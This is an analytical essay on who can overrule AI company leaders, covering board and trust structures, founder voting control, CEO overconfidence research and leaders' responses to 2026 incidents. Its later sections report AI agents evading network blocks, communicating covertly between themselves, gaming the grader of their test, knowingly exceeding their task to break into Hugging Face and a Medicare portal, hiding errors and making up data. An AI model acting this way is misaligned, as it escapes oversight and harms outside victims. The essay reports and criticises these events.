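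Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Two likely occasions for it to do so followed in 2026, when OpenAI slowed the development of Astra in August and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the first decision to the Preparedness Framework, which managers apply themselves, and Saachi Jain attributed the second to the model's test results. Outsiders know of no release that the committee stopped. It may have forced changes in private or approved everything it saw. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a yearly count of the launches the committee had delayed, which would reveal very little about the models.

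Gioino reports two further objections from Fried. Altman selected the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. If the company's directors approved a reckless launch, the Foundation could dismiss them, but most of the people voting would be those same directors. Fried doesn't expect trouble soon, but thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreements if its structure hindered a share sale. Bonta and Jennings could refuse. They are the only people in the arrangement who owe nothing to Altman, but they are elected, and their successors may care less.

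### Who can overrule Dario Amodei?

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Anthropic described it in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board picked the original five. Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, so the chief executive does not formally choose the people who are meant to check him.

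Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust and is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. According to Lichtenberg, one seat was empty as of October, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

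The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect one of five, and it was to gain a second and then a third, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, Novartis's chief executive, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority, four of seven.

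The majority held by the Trust's appointees lasted about a month. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investor, Yasmin Razavi. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for at least four months Dario Amodei could have won an evenly split vote on a model. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably have counted as a conflict, but a tied motion would have failed anyway. The trustees could have prevented these ties by filling the empty seat.

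Anthropic's share sale closed on November 20, 2026, and the company announced that buyers had taken about $93.5 billion worth of shares. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republishes a Reuters story, reports that the sale left the Trust with the right to elect four of seven directors, while the founders and ordinary shareholders elect the other three. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those three seats, so they can fill them without anyone else's support.

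The founders jointly own a company that holds the single share carrying the 50.1%, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Dario Amodei and his sister are two of the seven, so they need at least two others. If no majority agrees, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, Lichtenberg reports. This makes Amodei much easier to outvote than a founder who personally owns a majority. But the seven have worked together since they left OpenAI in 2020, and one of them, Jared Kaplan, took on the safety officer's job in 2024.

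If Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, they could not forbid it, because the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They could ask the directors they had elected to stop the launch or dismiss Amodei, and replace any who refused. That could take weeks, and the trustees would have to know about the launch. According to loops, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the Trust before some steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but loops does not list an ordinary release among them.

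The founding terms let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share rose as the Trust gained power, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Fried called this a "kill switch" and supported it, arguing that trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid extreme positions. But loops looked for it in the September charter and found only one way to convert the Trust's share, which required the Trust's agreement. Any mechanism for dissolving the Trust therefore had to be in its trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

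*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the new share structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees hold a special class of shares that vote only on limited matters. If that interpretation is right, trustees who tried to remove Amodei would face the same kinds of people who brought Altman back, close colleagues and staff, and this time they would have formal votes as well as the threat to resign. Requiring the employees' support still has some value, because it stops the founders from abolishing the Trust alone.

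Under the prospectus, the founders' special share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. The Trust's share has no end date, but Anthropic planned for losing it, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

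Soon after Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said that nothing like it could happen at Anthropic, partly because directors chosen by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders. Those duties may reassure investors, but they should worry anyone who relies on the Trust to stop a dangerous release. Israel's point probably has limits, because a public benefit corporation's directors may put the public purpose first if they have properly weighed the other interests. A careful dismissal on safety grounds could therefore survive a lawsuit, though no trustee or director at Anthropic has publicly attempted such a dismissal.

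### When founders hold the votes

A founder can keep control of a listed company by owning shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and other people own the remaining 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%, although other people bear 87% of any loss. He needs only about 9.1 shares for a majority, so he could sell almost a third of his stake and keep control.

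Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Webull also puts his voting control at about 60%. Meta's directors could vote to stop a release, but Zuckerberg could replace them with people who would allow it. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them and they could not make Zuckerberg deal with the problem. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, Ya Libnan reports.

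Elon Musk has even more control over SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Before the company went public in 2026, he held 12.3% of the ordinary shares and 93.6% of the shares that carry ten votes each, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026). His ten-vote shares let him elect a majority of the board, and his combined votes let him elect the rest, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus. Only the holders of ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Pension funds objected in a letter that "as a mathematical matter" he would have to vote against himself to be removed, Fortune (2026) reports. In early 2024, Musk had asked for about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, which he called "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned".

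Alphabet is different because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who started Google, hold just over half of the votes through shares with ten votes each. If they agree, they can replace the directors and so remove Pichai, but nobody has similar power over the two founders.

Investors have mostly accepted these arrangements, and many have done well from them. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with unequal voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market. Founders with promising companies may find it easier to demand extra votes, so the figure doesn't prove that founder control causes good returns. It also measures only shareholders' returns, and shareholders would bear only part of the damage if a model did serious harm.

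### Do directors have the time and knowledge to judge a model?

Directors with enough votes to overrule a chief executive still have to know when to do it. Toner later said that OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. The Decoder reports that senior management now briefs OpenAI's safety committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. This is a considerable improvement, but the briefings come from the executives whose launch the committee may need to stop.

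Astra gives some idea of how long the committee has to review a model. OpenAI released it on September 3, the date of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), almost four weeks after first warning that it might be Critical. If the committee followed the case from that warning, its part-time directors probably had enough time to read the evidence and question the people who produced it, but if it waited for the final finding, it had about two days. OpenAI was still strengthening its defences for part of those four weeks, so some of what the committee had to judge did not yet exist.

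The overseers' expertise varies. Kolter has studied machine learning since the early 2000s, and Nakasone led the US military's Cyber Command, so their committee was well equipped to scrutinize a model that can hack. According to KSL, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, and Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

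A director can refuse to release a model without knowing how to build one. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, work in which an executive regularly has to decide whether other people's evidence is good enough. He could ask what would catch the forbidden hacking requests that a model fails to refuse, and demand to hear from the tester who was least satisfied. But he couldn't easily discover that nobody had run a particular test, or that a manager had left a result out of the summary. Drug companies face regulators who examine the trial data themselves, and directors of large companies rely on outside auditors to check the accounts.

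A safety committee could hire its own specialists to do similar work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that is one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about Kolter's committee, particularly if it "is actually able to hire staff and play a robust role". Two or three engineers who reported to Kolter and had access to the raw test results could check management's briefings for him.

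## How far should founders' own judgement be trusted?

Founders deserve considerable trust about how their models work and when to stop one, but much less when one founder decides alone that a risk is worth taking. That founder profits from going ahead, other people share the danger, and outsiders can seldom check what the founder tells them. Several founders have said much the same about themselves, though few have given up power as a result.

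### Why rely on founders at all?

Founders have watched AI systems misbehave for longer than almost anyone else. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a neat theory of it can turn out to be wrong. Companies have found their models flattering users, deceiving them, and cheating at tasks by hacking the software the models were working in. Someone who has dealt with such surprises for a decade will probably notice the next one sooner than a legislator would.

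Founders' expertise is a good reason to ask them what a model can do, but it doesn't settle how much danger other people should accept. An engineer knows better than anyone in the valley how likely a dam is to burst, but the people who live below it should have a say in whether one chance in a thousand is low enough. Experts also disagree. Amodei and Altman built their companies on scaling laws that Hassabis doubted, and nobody could have told from their credentials who was right.

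Founders can also act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years ago models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they write most of the code that leading AI companies use. A law that takes two years to pass might well describe models that nobody uses any more.

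The need for speed justifies letting a founder halt a model without anyone else's approval, but it seldom justifies letting a founder release one that way. OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to show that a security alarm is false, which is too little time to wait for a vote in Congress. A release is rarely that urgent. The main exception is a model that finds security flaws, because attackers may discover the same flaws while defenders wait for it. Even then, a company can start with a few trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

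Founders who control the votes can refuse investors who want a launch this quarter. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work adds to the difficulty. A hired chief executive who feared dismissal might cut that work first. But voting control protects founders only from their shareholders. They still have to win customers and pay for computing power. Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI adopted a for-profit structure because it could not otherwise raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

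A founder's control can also outlast the judgement that justified it. In 2017, when OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company, Musk wanted complete control of it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the court Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When his co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk supposedly replied that maybe control should pass to his children. Altman is hardly a neutral witness, but Ilya Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss him, also testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Newsday (2026).

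The timing of the founders' warnings is perhaps the best evidence in their favour, because they came too early to be easily dismissed as advertising. Amodei left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and helped to found Anthropic in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT drew wide public attention to AI. He later told Fortune that, while making early language models, his group had come to believe that more computing power would keep improving the models almost without end, and that this would not be enough without work on safety.

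Yann LeCun dismisses Anthropic's more recent warnings. In November 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused the company of scaring legislators into regulating openly published models "out of existence", Rogelberg reports. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta published such models. A more troubling objection is that a founder can sincerely fear a technology and still build it. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei's essay essentially affirms his commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Musk testified that AGI must be developed safely. Yet he once called a young OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher cautioned him that a race for AGI could be unsafe, according to Local News Matters.

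### Who elected them?

In an interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

In his essay, Amodei ranks the groups he fears could use powerful AI to seize power or entrench it. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies themselves. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. These companies have the models, the data centres and the expertise, and some could in theory use their products to brainwash hundreds of millions of users. Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses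 such as fraud, can handle this risk. He suggests that companies promise publicly not to stockpile military hardware, turn their products into propaganda or let one person use vast computing power without answering for it.

Founders could fairly reply that nobody elects the head of an airline either, but an airline cannot certify its own new aircraft, and its passengers choose to board. An epidemic planned with ChatGPT's help would also harm people who have never used it. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, asks whether readers would want Altman to decide unilaterally on releasing a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman or someone he designates makes that decision, although the board can reverse it.

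Altman also rejects one-man control. In a 2024 interview he said that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, and that he wanted "a robust governance system", according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was asked if he trusts himself*. According to Summify's summary of the same interview, he conceded that governance had failed when the board could not make his dismissal last. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that in April 2026 he wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". A month later he told the court that OpenAI's founders had not wanted AGI "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents".

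Altman's stated view has hardly changed, but his position is more secure now that most of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 have left the board.

In early 2024 Musk still wanted Tesla's shareholders to be able to overrule him, but two years later he took SpaceX public under rules that make him practically impossible to remove. A year after Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making the decisions about AI, Anthropic's share sale left the founders in control of some board seats and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in control of the rest. That is more outside control than Musk or Zuckerberg accepts, but a few people still make the decisions.

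According to VandeHei, Hassabis once expected scientists and global leaders to govern the laboratory that developed modern AI, and the public to see the technology only after the big problems were solved. Under that plan, nobody would have had to rely on Hassabis alone, but voters would have had little say.

### Can a sincere founder still be biased?

Dave Karpf, who often analyses technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that good intentions shift in predictable ways towards what makes money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei's plan called for outside evaluators at every frontier developer, common rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf argues that every part of the plan would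 benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants governments to require, and that Amodei would revise any part that got in the company's way. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

A founder can honestly misjudge whether a model is safe enough because he hopes that it is. Suppose he faces twenty ambiguous test results in a year and his hopes tip his answer in only three cases. The company has then gone ahead three times when it should have waited, and he can defend every decision with a clear conscience. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, seems to have had something similar in mind when he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation.

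The sums involved are large enough to distort anyone's judgement. Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI's mission was his first priority, but his journal contained notes on how he might make a billion dollars. Local News Matters estimates that he has since made about thirty times that. Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. But he has billions of dollars in companies that work with OpenAI, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. They include the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. Altman testified that he generally stood aside from decisions where his interests might conflict. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told the court that Altman had been forthright about those interests and had sent the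 board a note detailing them.

Karpf's evidence does not prove that Amodei's proposals are bad, or even that he made them out of self-interest. A company that thought testing was vital would start testing before its rivals and would then gain if a law forced them to catch up, but a cynical company would support the same law. Amodei also told Fortune that businesses value "trust and reliability", and if he is right, some safety work pays for itself. It is also unclear whether delaying the share sale would have made any model safer.

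Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he firmly believes government action will also be necessary. He wants the rules to be limited until there is stronger evidence of danger, because he thinks regulation often backfires. Someone who profits from light regulation might well find that argument more persuasive than he should, but legislators can judge it on its merits.

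Karpf is more convincing about incentives than about Amodei, because anyone in Amodei's job would face the same incentives. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026) argues similarly that the industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads OpenAI. If so, replacing a founder with a nicer person would help less than giving somebody else the power to refuse him.

### Do companies end up with overconfident leaders?

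Overconfidence differs from greed because an overconfident chief executive believes he is doing the right thing and often bets his own money on it. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured overconfidence using executives' stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Most chief executives already have much of their wealth tied up in the company, so a prudent one uses his options and sells the shares well before the options expire. Malmendier and Tate classified a chief executive as overconfident if he held options into their final year even though the shares were worth at least 40% more than the fixed price.

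Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, applied the measure to 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. The odds that a company would buy another were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If an ordinary chief executive had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 15% chance. Investors also reacted worse to overconfident chief executives' deals, with the buyer's shares losing an average of 0.9% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million rather than $12 million.

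Malmendier and Tate don't think these executives held their options because they knew something good about the company, since they typically lost money by waiting. A taste for risk doesn't explain their behaviour well either, because they preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. The results also held when the researchers identified overconfidence by how often the business press had called an executive confident or optimistic.

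*Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) reviews the decade of research that followed. In newer data, their measure classified about 40% of chief executives as overconfident. One survey asked finance chiefs for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's future return, and the actual return fell inside that range only 36% of the time. Other researchers found that companies are more likely to promote overconfident executives, which is sensible because companies with overconfident leaders tend to innovate more. Investors choose which founders to fund, and they have probably favoured confidence at least as strongly as companies do when promoting executives. VandeHei attributes Altman's fundraising to his ability to "sell anyone on anything".

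None of this research measured the leaders of AI companies, and the option test would not work on them, because a founder may keep his shares for their voting power and Altman has no direct stake to sell. The merger study left out newly listed companies and measured losses to shareholders rather than harm to the public. Some of the effects are also small. In the newer data, when cash was plentiful, overconfident chief executives raised investment only slightly more than others did.

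Malmendier and Tate define overconfidence as overestimating one's own abilities, not as optimism about the world. A founder can therefore be gloomy about AI in general and still be far too sure that he will handle it better than his rivals. Amodei and Altman talk about catastrophe more than most executives do, but that doesn't rule out this kind of overconfidence.

The research is most useful for choosing a remedy. Paying a chief executive in shares may restrain a selfish one, but it will do little to restrain one who already believes he is making shareholders richer. The need to raise money restrains him somewhat, because he thinks the company's shares are worth more than investors will pay and hesitates to sell them. That restraint weakens when investors are more optimistic than he is, as the buyers in Anthropic's very large share sale may have been.

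Independent directors seem to help more. *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs* (Kolasinski and Li, 2013) found that strong, independent boards helped overconfident chief executives avoid honest mistakes when buying companies. Chief executives also made better acquisitions after losing money trading their own company's shares. Founders might learn from small AI accidents in the same way, but society can't rely on such learning to prevent a first mistake that kills thousands of people.

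### What former colleagues swore about Altman

Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On May 18 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

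Altman won because the claims were brought too late, so the verdict did not settle whether he is honest. During three weeks of evidence, several people who had worked closely with him testified that he was often dishonest. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". Helen Toner said that the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Mira Murati was asked whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." Tasha McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Futurism.

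Altman disputed this, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer pressed him on whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," DW reports. He attributed the events of 2023 partly to misunderstandings and said that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to KEYT. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always seemed honest in their direct dealings. OpenAI's lawyers called the attack character assassination and pointed out that the vast majority of employees had signed the letter asking for his return.

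Some of Altman's critics had reasons to be harsh. Musk and Murati run competing companies, and Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. But Sutskever wrote his memo before any lawsuit began, and he testified against Altman despite regretting his part in the dismissal. Achiam's evidence doesn't contradict the critics' accounts, because a person can be candid with one colleague and mislead another. The testimony is strong enough that directors should not accept Altman's unsupported word on whether a model is safe. It is much weaker evidence on whether his rivals are more truthful, because no court has spent three weeks questioning their former colleagues.

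The trial also showed that outsiders may wait years for such evidence. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Murati wrote Altman a private memo complaining that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos, and that OpenAI's approach was to do everything and do it fast. The memo became public more than three years later because a rival billionaire had sued.

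## What have leaders done when they were warned or their systems caused harm?

OpenAI's leaders acted quickly, and made some sacrifices, when another company had already noticed the damage, but they took weeks to tell the victim when only OpenAI knew. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and none of the four companies noticed while it was happening. To judge the leaders, outsiders need to find out what the company knew, who there knew it, what they decided and how soon they told anyone else.

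### The emails to OpenAI's executives

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no new security measures. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on September 29, and Business Standard also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

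The Times also heard from independent researchers who had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded them.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, gives staff channels for reporting problems and acts promptly when researchers find a flaw. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that he conceded the company needed to improve faster. A reporting channel is little use if the people who receive the reports decide that the launch date matters more. Executives at a large company get many warnings, most of which come to nothing, but they could have checked this one easily by asking which tests were running without a monitor and what adding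 one would take.

Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. The published accounts don't establish which executives answered the emails. Since the summer, OpenAI's leaders have acted on at least one internal warning by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Eight weeks of signs before the Hugging Face break-in

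According to OpenAI's technical report, in early May an agent in training tried to get around the block on its internet access when it could not finish its task. Within days, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving notes for one another on a shared server, and by May 26 some had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the server this way, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

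On June 27, after a security alarm, on-call staff found the message board and agents using the server to move around the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server. The security team took it offline on July 5, fixed the security holes it had found and let hacking tests resume on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

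One team had seen the message board in May and another in June, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. That may well be true, and it is consistent with the emails. The two employees had warned about poor monitoring in general, and poor monitoring makes executives less likely to hear about a particular danger.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had been in its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI's investigators began to suspect their own models only after a separate alarm on July 19. They made the connection on July 20 and told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI told the public on July 21, one day after it understood what had happened but eight weeks after its staff first saw agents getting out. OpenAI had gone a week without knowing about the break-in,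 and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats this monitoring failure as one of the main findings.

By July 23 the company's leaders had shut down the work that used the family of models responsible, and on July 25 they stopped all training and use of the main one. They also locked away that model's weights and delayed other training runs, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. They acted on this warning without waiting for a legal order. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena about a month later, in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

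OpenAI's leaders were less open about their own part in the incident. Fortune reported that Brockman avoided questions at a press event on July 23, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee, and published it on August 26. In the 37-page report, OpenAI admits that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report showed little reflection on how the company makes decisions or on its safety culture. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

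### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at its offices for six days. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board in roughly five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their test.

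The investigators also found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway. Any member of staff could have read these doubts at the time, which makes the lack of monitoring harder to excuse than if the models had hidden their plans.

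OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study, June 26 to July 13, and its own response to the incident was out of scope. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask who decided on June 27 that the test could continue, or what executives thought of the employees' emails. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators stated that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. When they pointed out that their first set of records was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more.

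METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. It also disclosed that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their choices about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations, in which outsiders could run the models themselves and interview staff, according to The Decoder. Interviews would matter most for judging leaders, because a transcript of an agent's reasoning can't show what an executive knew.

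### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. The agent had also reached three other Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that collects press reports.

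OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search billions of old training and test runs. Its security team had written up the breach by August 12. The company told the agency that runs the portal on September 10, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. That was 84 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI had documented it.

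Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government later released to reconstruct what followed. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read OpenAI's email about 36 hours after it arrived. They took until September 15 to confirm the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard only after nine days. The Australian government was also slow, but an email to a public inbox was a strange way to report that an AI system had broken into government computers. OpenAI could have telephoned a minister or the national cyber security agency.

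Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and that Marles said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Either Altman knew and did not tell a government whose systems his company's agent had entered, or his staff had known for weeks without telling him, though he was the person most likely to meet that government's officials.

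OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. The motive was respectable, but the result was bad, because a victim can fix a vulnerability or check its records while the investigation continues. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations on September 23. He had told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

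Five days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a parliamentary inquiry's hearing in Sydney on October 6, where he answered questions and described new measures to prevent a repeat. Altman, who had met Marles, did not attend, as Pearlman (2026) noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

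### Cases that came out later

In early September, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German community wiki earlier in the year and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after that report. Fortune reported that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives. In its statement, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the episode.

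OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing this sort of misbehaviour, and the argument has some merit. Reuters later reported ten more websites where the agents had left messages, and this was closer to spam than to hacking, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A reasonable manager might not think that every stray comment on a message board needs a public announcement. Still, OpenAI did not need an industry standard to tell the wiki's owners that its agents had overrun their site. It acknowledged that more transparency was necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

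In mid-September OpenAI began publishing cases under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). In the first six, models had done things like hide errors and make up data. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), so the public usually learned of a case months after it happened. But many of the cases embarrassed OpenAI without injuring anyone, and a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have kept some of them secret.

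### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's, and had disclosed four incidents by September 9. In each, a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a hacking test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where others could have downloaded it.

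In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned, although it could easily have blamed the false information it had given them about where they were. The models had found evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and recklessly continued. The assessment found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Anthropic gains little from publishing a finding of misalignment in models it plans to sell, so publishing it is evidence of candour. The finding is less useful for judging Anthropic's leaders, because the assessment is about what Claude did, while people were responsible for the faulty environment and for failing to notice the break-ins.

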